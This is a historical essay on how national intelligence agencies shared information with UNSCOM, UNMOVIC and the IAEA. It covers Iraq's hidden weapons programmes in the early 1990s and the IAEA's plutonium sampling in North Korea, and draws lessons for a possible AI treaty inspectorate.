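# Giving National Intelligence to International Inspectors: UNSCOM, the IAEA and Lessons for Monitoring AI

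## Why inspectors need national intelligence, and what each side risks

An international inspectorate checks whether states keep an agreement to limit or give up a weapon or a technology. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors have a legal right to enter a plant, measure what is there, take samples and question the staff. But they have no good way of finding a plant that a government has hidden, because they do not run agents, tap telephones or own spy satellites. National intelligence agencies do, but they cannot lawfully enter a building they suspect.

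Since 1991 governments and inspectors have tried to close this gap by working together: governments pass on what their intelligence agencies suspect, and inspectors go and look. This has uncovered hidden weapons work, but it has also brought inspectors forged documents, accusations of bias and, in Iraq in the 1990s, an espionage scandal. Designers of an inspectorate for artificial intelligence (AI) will face the same difficulty. No such body existed in December 2026, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) had already used the nuclear record to examine how states might check compliance with an AI treaty.

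### Three inspectorates, and what states hide from them

Most of the experience comes from three bodies, the oldest of which is the IAEA, founded in 1957. Its system of declarations, measurements and inspections is called safeguards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept it. A 35-state Board of Governors receives the safeguards reports and can find a state in non-compliance.

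The other two bodies dealt only with Iraq. After the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and provided for the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that it did. UNSCOM also assisted the IAEA, which handled the nuclear part of the work. By the United Nations' count, UNSCOM had sent out more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998, when inspections stopped. On 17 December 1999, the Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC inherited the same mandate, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* fact sheet. Its inspectors did not reach Iraq until November 2002, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts, four months before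 the American-led invasion. The Security Council ended the mandate in 2007 by 14 votes to 0, with Russia abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association.

All three started from declarations, in which the state lists its sites, materials and equipment for inspectors to check. Inspectors need little help with declared activity, because they can measure, count, compare buildings with their plans and watch cameras. Undeclared activity is whatever the state left off the list. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, Iraq declared 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons on 18 April 1991. Eleven months later it admitted to 89 more missiles and further chemical weapons. It said it had destroyed most of these on its own in the summer of 1991, which breached the resolution. Checking every item on the April list would not have revealed the other 89 missiles.

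Baker writes that nuclear inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and on their own more limited information, to detect undeclared sites. The IAEA's record suggests that this information is very important. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the agency's system, but an earlier version, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

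### The argument for sharing

Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that inspectorates and intelligence agencies have complementary strengths. Because states see inspectorates as legitimate, inspectors can go on site to verify declared activity and confirm or disprove allegations of cheating. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of something hidden. Investigating a secret site requires both, so the agencies have to share intelligence with inspectors. Acton says that arms control agreements generally permit this sharing, but that it remains controversial. It seemed to have become more common by 2014, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran. Despite the risks to both sides, Acton considers sharing critical to effective verification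 and wants governments and inspectorates to do more of it.

Practitioners have said much the same. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, recalled that information from a government had guided several inspections in 1991 and helped reveal important parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Governments, he said, had "eyes in the sky, ears in the ether", as well as access to defectors and a view of the market in weapons-related goods. UNMOVIC's results were more mixed. One tip led inspectors to a private home that held documents, mainly about enriching uranium with lasers, but others led to sites with no banned items. Blix counted even these visits as useful, because an empty site disproved a suspicion, and some visits found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving arms around for ordinary reasons. Inspectors are indeed there to clear a state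 as well as to catch it, but they lose time and credibility if they keep arriving at empty sites.

Acton's argument has a difficulty. Inspectors get access because states regard them as legitimate, and accepting secret intelligence from one government about another is among the quickest ways to lose that legitimacy. If sharing leads to inspectors losing access, the intelligence becomes worthless because nobody can follow it up. The case for sharing therefore depends on whether an inspectorate can receive intelligence in a way that inspected states will tolerate. Acton thinks it can, though the evidence since 1991 is mixed.

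Chesterman, in *Shared secrets*, considers it neither feasible nor desirable for international organisations to gather secrets themselves instead of relying on national agencies, though they should be able to receive and use sensitive information. *Sharing and Using Intelligence in International Organizations* (2000) is by Helene Boatner, who had spent some thirty years in American intelligence and another two supporting the US Mission to the United Nations. She wanted the UN to have a modest ability of its own to intercept signals in the field, for arms control among other purposes. But an inspectorate with listening equipment looks to its hosts very much like an intelligence service.

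### What the supplier risks

A state that supplies intelligence worries first about its sources and methods, meaning the people and techniques behind the information. An inspection can expose these even if nobody talks about them. If only twenty people know what goes on in a building and inspectors drive straight to it, the accused state has reason to think that one of the twenty has talked or that someone's phone is tapped. Blix therefore told the Council that suppliers must be able to count on strict confidentiality and very few readers.

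Governments also worry about leaks. Boatner advised assuming that anything a government gives an international organisation may soon reach all its members. The risk grows with the size of the organisation, and she did not think that sorting staff by nationality would help much, since some international officials have closer ties to another country than to their own. Chesterman's *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (2006) describes how agencies rank their partners in rings, with old allies that share rules for handling secrets at the centre and partners for occasional trades at the outer edge. Agencies often treat a state that cannot keep secrets much like one they must keep secrets from. By that standard, an inspectorate with staff from sixty countries, as UNMOVIC had in Iraq in early 2003, starts far from the centre.

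A supplier also loses control of what happens to its intelligence. Agencies deal with this through originator control, the supplying state's power to decide who else may see what it gave. This power is easy enough to exercise over one ally, but harder over a body that has to report to the Security Council or to a board of 35 governments and may need to confront the accused state with the evidence.

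Governments also risk embarrassment when they share intelligence. They knew a good deal about what Iraq had bought abroad, often because their own companies had sold it. The Washington Institute, an American research centre on the Middle East, reported that most were at first reluctant to give UNSCOM this information, and that the commission gained a measure of trust by handling it discreetly. There is some reason to expect an inspectorate to be discreet, because it gets nearly all of its intelligence from others. Chesterman cites a 1996 ruling in which a Canadian court reasoned that Canada, as a net importer of intelligence, had to care more than the United States about its reputation for keeping secrets.

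### What the inspectorate risks

The most obvious danger for inspectors is deception. Information that one state supplies about another, which the IAEA calls third-party information, may be mistaken, out of date or forged, and the inspectorate often cannot see enough to judge. Boatner noted that UNSCOM's suppliers would not discuss their sources, and that confidence in the information fell when inspectors failed to find what a tip described. A supplier that hides its source to protect it also hides the information's provenance, meaning where it came from and who passed it on. The inspectorate must then look for corroboration from evidence that does not depend on the original source. Two governments may seem to corroborate each other when both are repeating the same defector's story.

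Inspectors also risk becoming too dependent on the governments that help them. UNSCOM's operations cost roughly $25–30 million a year, but the United Nations valued the aircraft, equipment, facilities and experts that governments lent it at about twice the commission's cash spending. The United States supplied the U-2 reconnaissance planes that photographed Iraq for the commission, and according to Boatner, UNSCOM relied heavily on the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel for intelligence. An inspectorate may find it hard to doubt its main supplier, or to set its own priorities when most of its leads come from two or three governments. A smaller problem, according to Boatner, is that officials without a background in intelligence expect too much of it and suspect an agency of holding back when it fails to deliver.

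Dependence increases the third danger, that inspectors will appear to serve one government. This appearance can do damage even if every inspector is honest. The accused state has an interest in saying that the inspectors work for its enemies, and visible reliance on those enemies makes the charge plausible to other states whose support the inspectorate needs. Boatner thought that a multinational body would doubt any analysis that came without its evidence and supported one side of an international argument. She wanted governments to release as much supporting data as they could along with the analysis. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the supplier's wish to protect sources. Much of the history of Iraq and Iran that follows is bargaining over this conflict.

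### The legal footing

Resolution 687 contains no clause on receiving intelligence, but its wording leaves room for it. Under paragraph 9, UNSCOM was to inspect on the basis of Iraq's declarations and of "any additional locations" that the commission designated. Paragraph 13 extended this to the nuclear sites, with UNSCOM again choosing the additional locations and the IAEA inspecting them. Neither paragraph limits the sources UNSCOM could use to choose a location. The preamble mentions reports "in the hands of Member States" of Iraqi attempts to acquire materials for a nuclear weapons programme, so the Council knew that governments held relevant information.

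Later resolutions were more direct. From 1996 the Council required any country that learned of an Iraqi attempt to buy banned items to report it. In 2002, paragraph 10 of Resolution 1441, which the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces in full, explicitly asked all member states to give UNMOVIC and the IAEA any information related to prohibited programmes, and to recommend sites to inspect and people to interview. The two bodies were to report the results to the Council, so a government that supplied a tip gained no right to a private answer. This fits UNMOVIC's rule that intelligence should flow to inspectors and findings should not flow back privately to the supplier.

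These were special powers over one defeated country. Elsewhere the IAEA relies on Article VIII.A of its Statute, the agency's founding treaty, under which each member "should make available" information that would, in that member's judgement, be helpful to the agency. The next paragraph, on scientific results from projects the agency has assisted, uses the stronger "shall". Because Article VIII.A says only "should" and leaves each member to decide what would help, it lets the IAEA receive intelligence but gives it no right to anything a member withholds.

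Article VIII of the IAEA's statute, "Exchange of information", is an imperfect fit for intelligence. Its third paragraph directs the agency to make what it receives available in an accessible form, which suits scientific information better than secret intelligence. Article VII.F adds the missing protection by forbidding staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their duties, subject to their responsibilities to the agency. It also forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any outside source, so a government may give the IAEA information about a site but may not instruct it to inspect the site. In practice, information can be hard to distinguish from an instruction, especially when the government also pays a large part of the budget.

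Some arms control treaties went further and protected intelligence gathering itself. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, on missiles and missile defences, in which each accepted that the other would monitor it by "national technical means", a euphemism chiefly for satellites. Each promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately conceal things from them. Chesterman reads this as an effective right to collect intelligence on compliance. The arrangement worked between two powers that had their own satellites. Most IAEA members had nothing comparable, and their available substitute was an inspectorate that used other countries' intelligence. The Open Skies treaty of 1992 was another attempt to overcome this inequality. Its members fly over one another's territory with commercially available types of camera, and any member can obtain the pictures.

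### Three different complaints

Accused states, and sometimes inspectors, have objected to this exchange of intelligence on three grounds, which people tend to conflate in public disputes. They have objected that the intelligence is false, that it is true but the supplier has chosen it selectively, and that governments use the inspections to spy. Each objection can be valid without the others, and fixing one problem may not fix the rest. For example, a strict ban on passing findings back to suppliers could limit spying, but it would not stop inspectors from receiving forged letters.

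Inspectors can in principle settle whether evidence is false by visiting the site, examining the document, or asking for the original. A 2005 speech, preserved in the Instituto Fernando Henrique Cardoso's *Issues from Iraq war* (2005), blamed the American and British case for the 2003 war on poor intelligence, political hyping and "some pure fabrications". These are different faults, and even a genuine photograph can be used to support a false conclusion. For example, American analysts mistook trucks at an Iraqi munitions depot for chemical decontamination vehicles and inferred that Iraq had cleaned up the site before an inspection. Blix answered that the two satellite images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions between them could just as easily have been routine. His general rule was that inspectors must report only on evidence they can examine themselves and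 present publicly.

Laboratory tests cannot settle the complaint that intelligence is selective. Every document in a file may be authentic while the supplier withholds others that point the other way, or says nothing about a friendly state that is doing the same thing. Boatner describes a Cold War custom of not sharing intelligence about friends with other friends, and she expected governments to still find it hard to share judgements that reflect badly on friendly governments or on their own past conduct. Article VIII.A leaves them free to withhold such judgements. The inspectorate can look for other suppliers, ask what is missing and hold all states to the same standard of proof, but it cannot compel a government to be even-handed. Selective reporting is still no defence for a state with a hidden weapons plant, because that state has broken its agreement regardless of who reported it and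 why.

The charge of spying concerns the information that inspectors take out of the accused state, such as the layout of a military base, the routine of a leader's guards or the radio frequencies the guards use. A government at odds with that state would value this information for reasons unrelated to disarmament. The objection depends on who employs the inspectors, what equipment they carry and who sees their notes, so it stands even if the original tip was accurate. Baker expects the same objection from users of AI chips, who may fear that inspections would expose sensitive data and software to spies and saboteurs. He recommends developing secure ways to check the chips that preserve users' privacy before any treaty depends on them.

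## UNSCOM builds an office to receive intelligence, 1991–1995

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who became UNSCOM's first executive chairman in April 1991, expected a short and mainly technical job. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until it gave up its banned weapons, and he estimated that each day of delay cost the country about $30 million. He recalled in an interview for the *Yale-UN Oral History* (2000) that he had assumed Iraq would list what it had, and had hired weapons specialists to check the list quickly. He had made little provision for finding anything Iraq left off it.

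The assumption lasted a month or two. At al-Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, Ekeus found the remains of papers that someone had burned just before the first chemical team arrived, with scraps of chemical formulas still legible. In an earlier interview for the same project (1998), he estimated that Iraq had at first declared about a quarter of its missile programme, three-quarters of its chemical weapons, and none of its biological and nuclear weapons programmes, which left UNSCOM to find the rest itself. The chemical figure is rough, since he also put it at 60 per cent, and Iraq had withheld all its work on VX, the most poisonous of the nerve agents.

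Most of this account comes from the people who did the work. The Yale project also interviewed Scott Ritter (1998), a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in September 1991; David Kay (2000), an American who led early nuclear inspections; and Blix (2000), who ran the IAEA during those inspections. They spoke years later, and some of them had been rivals. Their accounts differ on dates and on who deserves credit.

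### From a photograph to an inspection

Ekeus began by asking governments what they knew. Ritter put the total at about 185 letters and 35 replies, but Ekeus remembered writing to a selected group and getting one answer in the first round, from the United States. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), by a former UNSCOM inspector, reports that the commission also sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments, and that some wrote back about sites Iraq had omitted.

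To handle this material, the commission's operations officer, Colonel Doug Englund, recruited Ritter, initially for three months, to help form an Information Assessment Unit at UN headquarters in New York. The unit's original duties were to receive what governments sent, keep it secure, file it so that colleagues could use it, and do enough basic analysis for operations officers to plan an inspection. Ritter says nobody intended it to become an independent intelligence service for the United Nations.

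Much of the early material was photographs from the American U-2, which began flying for UNSCOM in August 1991 by Ritter's account and in September by Tucker's. The unit listed the places to photograph and how often to photograph each one. The list went through the State Department to the Pentagon, and the US Air Force grouped nearby targets into one flight from Taif in Saudi Arabia. Ekeus's office told Iraq a couple of days ahead when and where the aircraft would cross the border, but not what it would photograph. The film went to Washington, where American interpreters processed it and sent UNSCOM prints with a written report on what they saw.

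This meant that one government was the first to interpret evidence on which the United Nations would act. UNSCOM later obtained the rolls of film as well and brought in photo interpreters from other countries to interpret them independently.

American officials marked the U-2 prints secret but releasable to UNSCOM and the IAEA, and forbade inspectors to take them into Iraq. Ritter admits that he and other chief inspectors broke this rule when a hand-drawn map was not good enough to get them to a site. The rules for satellite pictures were tighter. American briefers took the pictures back after showing them, and at first showed them only to Americans. UNSCOM's staff protested that a service to the United Nations had to be open to all its inspectors. The United States gave way and relaxed originator control considerably, letting the commission decide who needed to see the pictures. Those people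 often included Russians and French.

Analysts looked for features that did not fit a site's stated purpose, such as a double fence with watchtowers or new ventilation on a factory roof. They also searched for copies of known plants, because Iraq sometimes had foreign contractors build one plant and then built a copy elsewhere without them. UNSCOM could send a helicopter to photograph a suspicious site from close range, and then send inspectors if it still looked suspicious. Ekeus estimated that about 90 per cent of these suspicions proved unfounded.

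Tips from governments needed the same checking. Ekeus found that governments had carefully packaged most of the early ones to steer UNSCOM in a direction that suited them. But a detail that meant little to the agency that supplied it, such as a single name from a defector, could be decisive for analysts who had the inspection records.

Small groups of specialists in each type of weapon then proposed sites, and Ekeus chose which to inspect. Planners chose each team to suit its target, with chemists for a chemical plant, for example, or linguists where they expected documents. The team trained in Bahrain, and most inspectors learned their destination only when they reached the gate. Only Ekeus, the mission planner, the team leader and the analysts who had recommended the site knew it beforehand. The Iraqi escorts tried to guess the destination from the convoy's route. Once a convoy turned south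 out of Baghdad, they could call off the alert at sites in every other direction.

Bahrain also had Gateway, a secure office that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran to support UNSCOM. Inspection teams received the latest intelligence there before entering Iraq and reported what they had found when they left. The four governments analysed these debriefings at home and sent the results to the unit in New York. Kay went to Gateway on Ekeus's instructions and thought the exchange necessary. He argued that analysts who only look at photographs get a strange idea of a country, and that their briefings will not improve unless someone who has been there corrects them.

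UNSCOM therefore had no equivalent of the one-way rule that UNMOVIC later adopted. Inspectors signed an undertaking to report only to the chairman, but he could and did authorise them to tell governments what they had seen. Kay's argument for this is good with regard to accuracy, but it does not rebut the charge of spying.

Ira Jacobs, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, argued in a 1999 paper for the Canadian Forces College that the commission was an intelligence agency because it directed, collected, processed and distributed intelligence. United Nations officials preferred the word "information". Tucker's description of the unit in 1996 supports Jacobs's view. By then the unit was identifying most of the sites for surprise inspections itself, and expertise on Iraq's weapons had moved from national agencies to New York.

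### UNSCOM chooses the nuclear sites, the IAEA inspects them

The United States had wanted UNSCOM to handle the nuclear work too, because the IAEA had inspected Iraq before the war and noticed nothing wrong. Ekeus writes in his memoir, *Iraq Disarmed* (2023), that France and Britain insisted on a role for the agency. Resolution 687 therefore split the nuclear work between the two bodies, and the Security Council gave the IAEA's share to its director general, Blix, rather than to the agency itself. This bypassed the agency's Board of Governors, on which Iraq almost always had a seat, according to Kay.

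Governments gave their intelligence to UNSCOM, which analysed it and picked the targets. The Action Team, a small group that Blix had set up apart from the IAEA's ordinary inspectors, carried out the inspections. Kay carried site designations from Ekeus that needed only Kay's signature to take effect. Blix says that his staff had very little part in the analysis. This division of work soon proved impractical, since a chief inspector needs to know why he is going somewhere, and governments gradually began to brief the IAEA as well.

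The way American officials shared intelligence caused resentment. Their briefers worked from an approved script and went to New York first and Vienna second. In Vienna they would not speak inside the UN building, so IAEA officials had to go to the US mission to hear them. Kay thought the symbolism "just awful" and the arrangement pointless, because the briefers had to assume that anything they said would get out anyway. Blix and his deputies were convinced that UNSCOM was getting more intelligence. Kay believed they were wrong in 1991 but right later, when governments had come to see the IAEA as less determined.

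Ritter adds that UNSCOM also withheld information from the IAEA, because it thought the agency careless with secrets. IAEA officials, as he tells it, felt they had no right to hide anything from a colleague whose country sat on the agency's board, even if he was likely to report it home. The two bodies also disagreed about the burden of proof. Ekeus presumed Iraq guilty until it showed otherwise, whereas the IAEA, which was used to friendly cooperation with its members, presumed it innocent. Tucker concluded that one agency should have been in charge of everything. The split arguably had an advantage, though, because the people who chose a nuclear site on secret evidence did not make the final judgment about what it contained.

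### The pursuit of the calutrons

The first major success came in June 1991. UNSCOM did not yet have the Information Assessment Unit or U-2 flights, so American intelligence reached the inspectors more or less raw.

An IAEA team had already visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre and found little except signs of a clean-up. American analysts then saw in satellite photographs that Iraqi workers had buried large objects beside the site before the inspectors came, and had begun to dig them up as the inspectors left. One analyst happened to have studied another bombed site during the war and remembered the same odd shapes there, but nobody could say what they were.

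Tucker writes that a human source helped to explain them. They were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by weight and can enrich the metal for a bomb. The United States had used calutrons in its wartime bomb programme but dropped them as inefficient, so hardly any photo interpreters would have recognised one. According to Blix, American laboratories also had evidence of uranium enrichment from tiny particles on the clothes of freed hostages, whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha before the war. Inspectors seldom get such corroboration, with a photograph, an informant and a laboratory test separately pointing towards the same conclusion.

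Kay went to Baghdad with the second team to demand the objects. He wanted to confront Iraqi officials with the photographs, as the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson had done with the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, but Washington refused. Kay understood, though not first-hand, that President Bush had made the decision personally. As the team had feared, the Iraqi officials said they had no idea what the inspectors were talking about.

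They then drove the inspectors to the wrong place, which the inspectors discovered using a satellite positioning device, and turned them back from a military camp. Kay and two colleagues drove round the camp's fence, climbed on the roof of their Land Rover and photographed men moving objects of the shape they were looking for, but the inspectors still could not get in. Blix called back the team's leader, Maurizio Zifferero, and about half of the inspectors, leaving Kay with five or six people.

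Until then the IAEA had told Iraq at least a day ahead where it was going. This time Kay told his escorts only that he was heading "toward" the earlier camp. American analysts had located the objects again at a base a little further along the road. Kay had a coded description of the base, but it put the landmarks on the wrong side of the highway. His driver overshot the gate, crossed the grass between the lanes and got there before the escorts.

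The base commander refused to open the gate but allowed inspectors to climb a water tower just inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their video, dust clouds rise behind the base from trucks leaving by a back exit. The analysts had said there was no such exit. The inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of more than 85 vehicles until soldiers fired warning shots. Kay telephoned Ekeus, who ordered the team to withdraw and reported to the Security Council the same morning. Tucker dates the chase to 28 June 1991 and places it at Fallujah. Ekeus thought it happened at Abu Ghraib, where Tucker says Iraq had earlier kept the team out of a barracks.

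Iraq's ambassador told the Council that the trucks carried agricultural equipment. Three or four weeks later inspectors caught up with the calutrons. Kay says nobody questioned after that that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence had been right about the objects and the base but wrong about the landmarks and the exits. The inspectors were banned from showing it to Iraq, so they took their own photographs, which the United Nations could use as it liked.

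A second tip came in September 1991, when defectors told UNSCOM where in central Baghdad Iraq was hiding nuclear documents. Ekeus and Blix both hesitated because a search could endanger the team, but Ekeus then ordered it. The inspectors found designs for a nuclear weapon. On 24 September, according to Tucker, Iraqi soldiers trapped them in the car park because they refused to leave the papers behind. After four days the soldiers let them go with the documents, although Ekeus says that Iraq had seized some by force and never returned them all. The discoveries of 1991 also led the IAEA to reform its own safeguards.

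### Supplier records and the biological programme

Tips of this kind soon yielded little. After 1992, Tucker writes, inspectors repeatedly raided places where national agencies suspected missiles, germs or nuclear material, and found nothing. He blames Iraqi counterintelligence, which bugged hotel rooms, tapped telephones and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Another likely reason is that Iraq had already destroyed much of what the inspectors were looking for, as it claimed in 1992. Surprise visits alone could not distinguish between these explanations, because either could account for an empty building.

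Trade records were more useful, because Iraq had bought so much abroad. UNSCOM would take a name or serial number found in Iraq to the government of the exporting country, ask for access to the company, and tell no one else. Members of the US Congress wanted Ekeus to publish the suppliers' names, but he refused because he thought a government would not help again if its companies suffered for its help. Kay found that companies declined to cooperate when approached without their government's backing.

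These records mattered most in the search for biological weapons, which Iraq denied ever having had. The suspect plant was Al Hakam, in the desert outside Baghdad, where Iraq said it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Inspectors doubted this because the plant was remote and had a double fence and watchtowers, unusual security for a feed factory. Iraqi officials also handed over drawings of the building that left out the ventilation system, and the drying equipment could make particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to inhale.

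The Al Hakam plant lacked the safety barriers that a Western laboratory would have around dangerous germs. Many inspectors concluded that nobody could have made weapons there, because they assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as a Western government would.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed the whole biological file and tried to account for the equipment and growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired, according to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. That December UNSCOM wrote to a handful of governments asking about sales of biological materials. Israel supplied copies of documents on the sale of 10 tons of growth media by a British company, Oxoid, according to JTA's *Israeli intelligence helped U.N. obtain Iraqi confession*, which cites the *New York Times*.

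Suppliers' figures showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media in 1988 alone, and inspectors could account for only 22. Iraq said that the other 17 tons had gone to hospitals for diagnosing patients, and that the four clinics holding the stock had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. The missing media were also mostly of the wrong types for hospital use, and they had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packets of a kilogram or less, because media spoil quickly once opened.

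Export records also helped to answer French and Russian experts who doubted that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. The experts had argued that a weapons plant there would need a high-powered ventilator, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*. The records showed that Iraq had ordered one, and interviews established that it was meant for Al Hakam, though it had not been installed. UNSCOM reported its findings on the biological programme to the Security Council in April 1995. In July, Iraq admitted that it had made biological warfare agents.

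Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan the following month. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's military industries (Baram 1995, *Turmoil in Iraq*). Ekeus, Zifferero and the Russian inspector Nikita Smidovich questioned him in Amman on 22 August for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*. The interpreter came from the Jordanian royal court. Tucker repeats a *Der Spiegel* account that Kamel had recognised UNSCOM's own interpreter as one of his former agents and refused to talk in front of him.

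Kamel's defection had its greatest effect in Baghdad. The Iraqi government, apparently hoping to reduce the value of his revelations, led UNSCOM to a farm that it said was his. Crates in a chicken house there held some 40 tons of documents, videotapes, computer disks and weapons components. From the documents UNSCOM learned how far Iraq had got with designing a nuclear warhead, which it had mostly only suspected until then. According to the United Nations' chronology of the commission, Iraq also admitted in August that it had put biological agents into weapons, which it had still denied in July.

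Iraq's ambassador often said that UNSCOM had found nothing without the Iraqi government's help. Ekeus insisted that his inspectors had done most of the detecting and had reported the full biological programme to the Council before Kamel left. Tucker calls the documents a windfall, but one that confirmed many of UNSCOM's existing suspicions. The dates support Ekeus on the main point, since the April report and the July admission both came before Kamel's departure. But he goes too far in saying that the commission already had the full programme, because Iraq had not yet admitted to the weapons themselves. Supplier records and analysis could show that Iraq had grown germs on an industrial scale, but they revealed much less about what it had done with them.

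### The opening to Israel

Israel had answered UNSCOM's first appeal in 1991 with a three-page memorandum of rough estimates. Ritter later learned that Israel had then sent its intelligence to Washington, hoping the Americans would pass it on. American rules barred them from releasing another country's intelligence unless they could confirm it from their own sources, so the material piled up. Ritter urged Ekeus for years to approach Israel directly, but Ekeus replied that this was too politically sensitive.

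By 1994 UNSCOM's raids were finding nothing, and it believed that Iraq was keeping weapons components on trucks and moving them ahead of the inspectors. American photo analysis dealt mainly with fixed sites such as factories, while Israel had long experience of tracking individual vehicles in Lebanon. Early that year Yaakov Amidror, the head of research in Israeli military intelligence, came to New York with American approval and offered Ekeus help. Israeli experts followed with papers in the spring and summer. UNSCOM's scientists searched the papers for chemical formulas and missile technology. When Ritter read them that autumn, he saw that they also described how Iraq was hiding things, which nobody had followed up.

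Ritter asked to go to Israel. By his account, Ekeus told him, "If this gets out, we're dead," and then approved the trip. Ritter, Smidovich and a German colleague went in October and proposed closer cooperation to the director of military intelligence, Uri Saguy. In December Saguy turned down some of their requests as too dangerous for both sides, but he agreed that his experts would help to plan operations. They still needed a pretext that Israeli politicians would accept, and they used U-2 film. UNSCOM would bring rolls of film to Israel, where Israeli and UNSCOM interpreters would study them together, and whatever they noticed would give the Israelis a reason to release related intelligence. The United States agreed, and the work began in earnest in July 1995.

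Ritter thought Israel's contribution was perhaps the most valuable UNSCOM received from any government, and says it drove much of his work from 1996 to 1998. He is not a neutral judge, because he had pressed for the arrangement and then ran it. Iraq later complained that he had served on 28 inspection teams, which visited 475 sites and found no hidden weapons. He answered that armed guards had often stopped the teams at the gate. The records of growth media were more clearly useful, because they helped to get an admission from Iraq.

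The political risk was clear from the start. Iraq had fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and UNSCOM was now taking aerial photographs of Iraq to Israeli military intelligence. Even if both sides used the photographs only for disarmament, Israeli interpreters could hardly avoid seeing whatever else was on the film. The arrangement also depended on Ritter, because the Israelis said they would work only with him. The United Nations had stopped paying him in 1994, and from July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid his salary under a contract the American government had to renew every six months.

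Blix said in 2000 that UNSCOM had been free to work with any intelligence service, including Israel's. But he listed the exposure of its cooperation with Israel among the reasons many Security Council members had lost faith in the commission. He also cited allegations, which he had not investigated, that governments had used UNSCOM to collect secrets unrelated to banned weapons.

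## The IAEA begins to use intelligence: Iraq's lesson and North Korea, 1991–1997

In Vienna, Blix had to deal with his own agency's failure to detect secret nuclear work in Iraq before the war. Some of it had gone on at sites that IAEA inspectors visited, in buildings next to the ones they inspected. According to the first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, the agency could have done some things better, but the main fault lay in the safeguards system.

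That system worked like a financial audit. A state kept accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compared the accounts with what they could count and weigh. The agreements' term for any difference was "material unaccounted for". An audit could catch a state that took uranium out of a declared store, but not a state that had kept the material out of its accounts from the start. Another Brookhaven paper, *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), explains that after Iraq it was clear that the IAEA also had to be able to detect undeclared material and activities.

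Inspectors therefore needed grounds for doubting a declaration and a right to act on the doubt. The safeguards agreements already gave the IAEA that right by allowing a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, if the agency considers the information a state has provided "not adequate" for it to do its job. The clause does not limit what may lead the agency to that view, so a tip that a government volunteered under Article VIII.A of the Statute could lead to a special inspection, as long as the agency itself judged the state's account inadequate.

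In practice nobody used the clause, because a special inspection implied that the state was under suspicion. In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections and to additional information and locations, though it expected to need them only rarely, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). The British prime minister had told a member of Parliament that the agency could not inspect undeclared activities without information pointing to them, in a written answer to a question about help from the security services (Hansard, 1991).

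Governments were less willing to share information about trade, which was proving very useful to UNSCOM. In 1992 the IAEA's staff asked states to report their production, stocks, exports and imports of sensitive nuclear equipment. Japan opposed the whole proposal, and Canada and the United States opposed parts of it, according to the second volume of the Brookhaven *Review* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). The scheme that the Board accepted in February 1993 was voluntary and covered only exports and imports, and the IAEA had no right to verify the reports.

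### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not come into force until 10 April 1992. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the official account of what followed. On 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking the declaration the same month. At the Yongbyon nuclear research centre they found a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was designed to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means dissolving the fuel and separating out plutonium that can be used in a bomb. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and showed the inspectors the plutonium and the liquid waste.

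The inspectors took samples. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes whose proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and waste from the same batch should reflect the same history. By July 1992 the IAEA had found that the plutonium did not match the history North Korea had given for the fuel, and that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other. Blix described this as "two gloves and they don't fit".

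North Korea had agreed to the sampling voluntarily and apparently did not know how much it could reveal. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from the American government laboratory PNNL, quotes an IAEA official whom the transcript calls Demetrius. He says that the agency had only just acquired the technique through its work in Iraq, and that North Korea found out what a swab could show "much later" and "with great anguish".

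If North Korea had reprocessed fuel more than once, the extra waste had to be somewhere. The IAEA asked to see two places at Yongbyon that it had reason to link to nuclear waste, and North Korea allowed brief visits in September. One place had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building under military control that appeared to have one storey, and inspectors saw only that storey. The agency later obtained information that the building had another level below ground. It asked to go back and take samples there, and then asked to see a site across the road from a waste store North Korea had already shown it.

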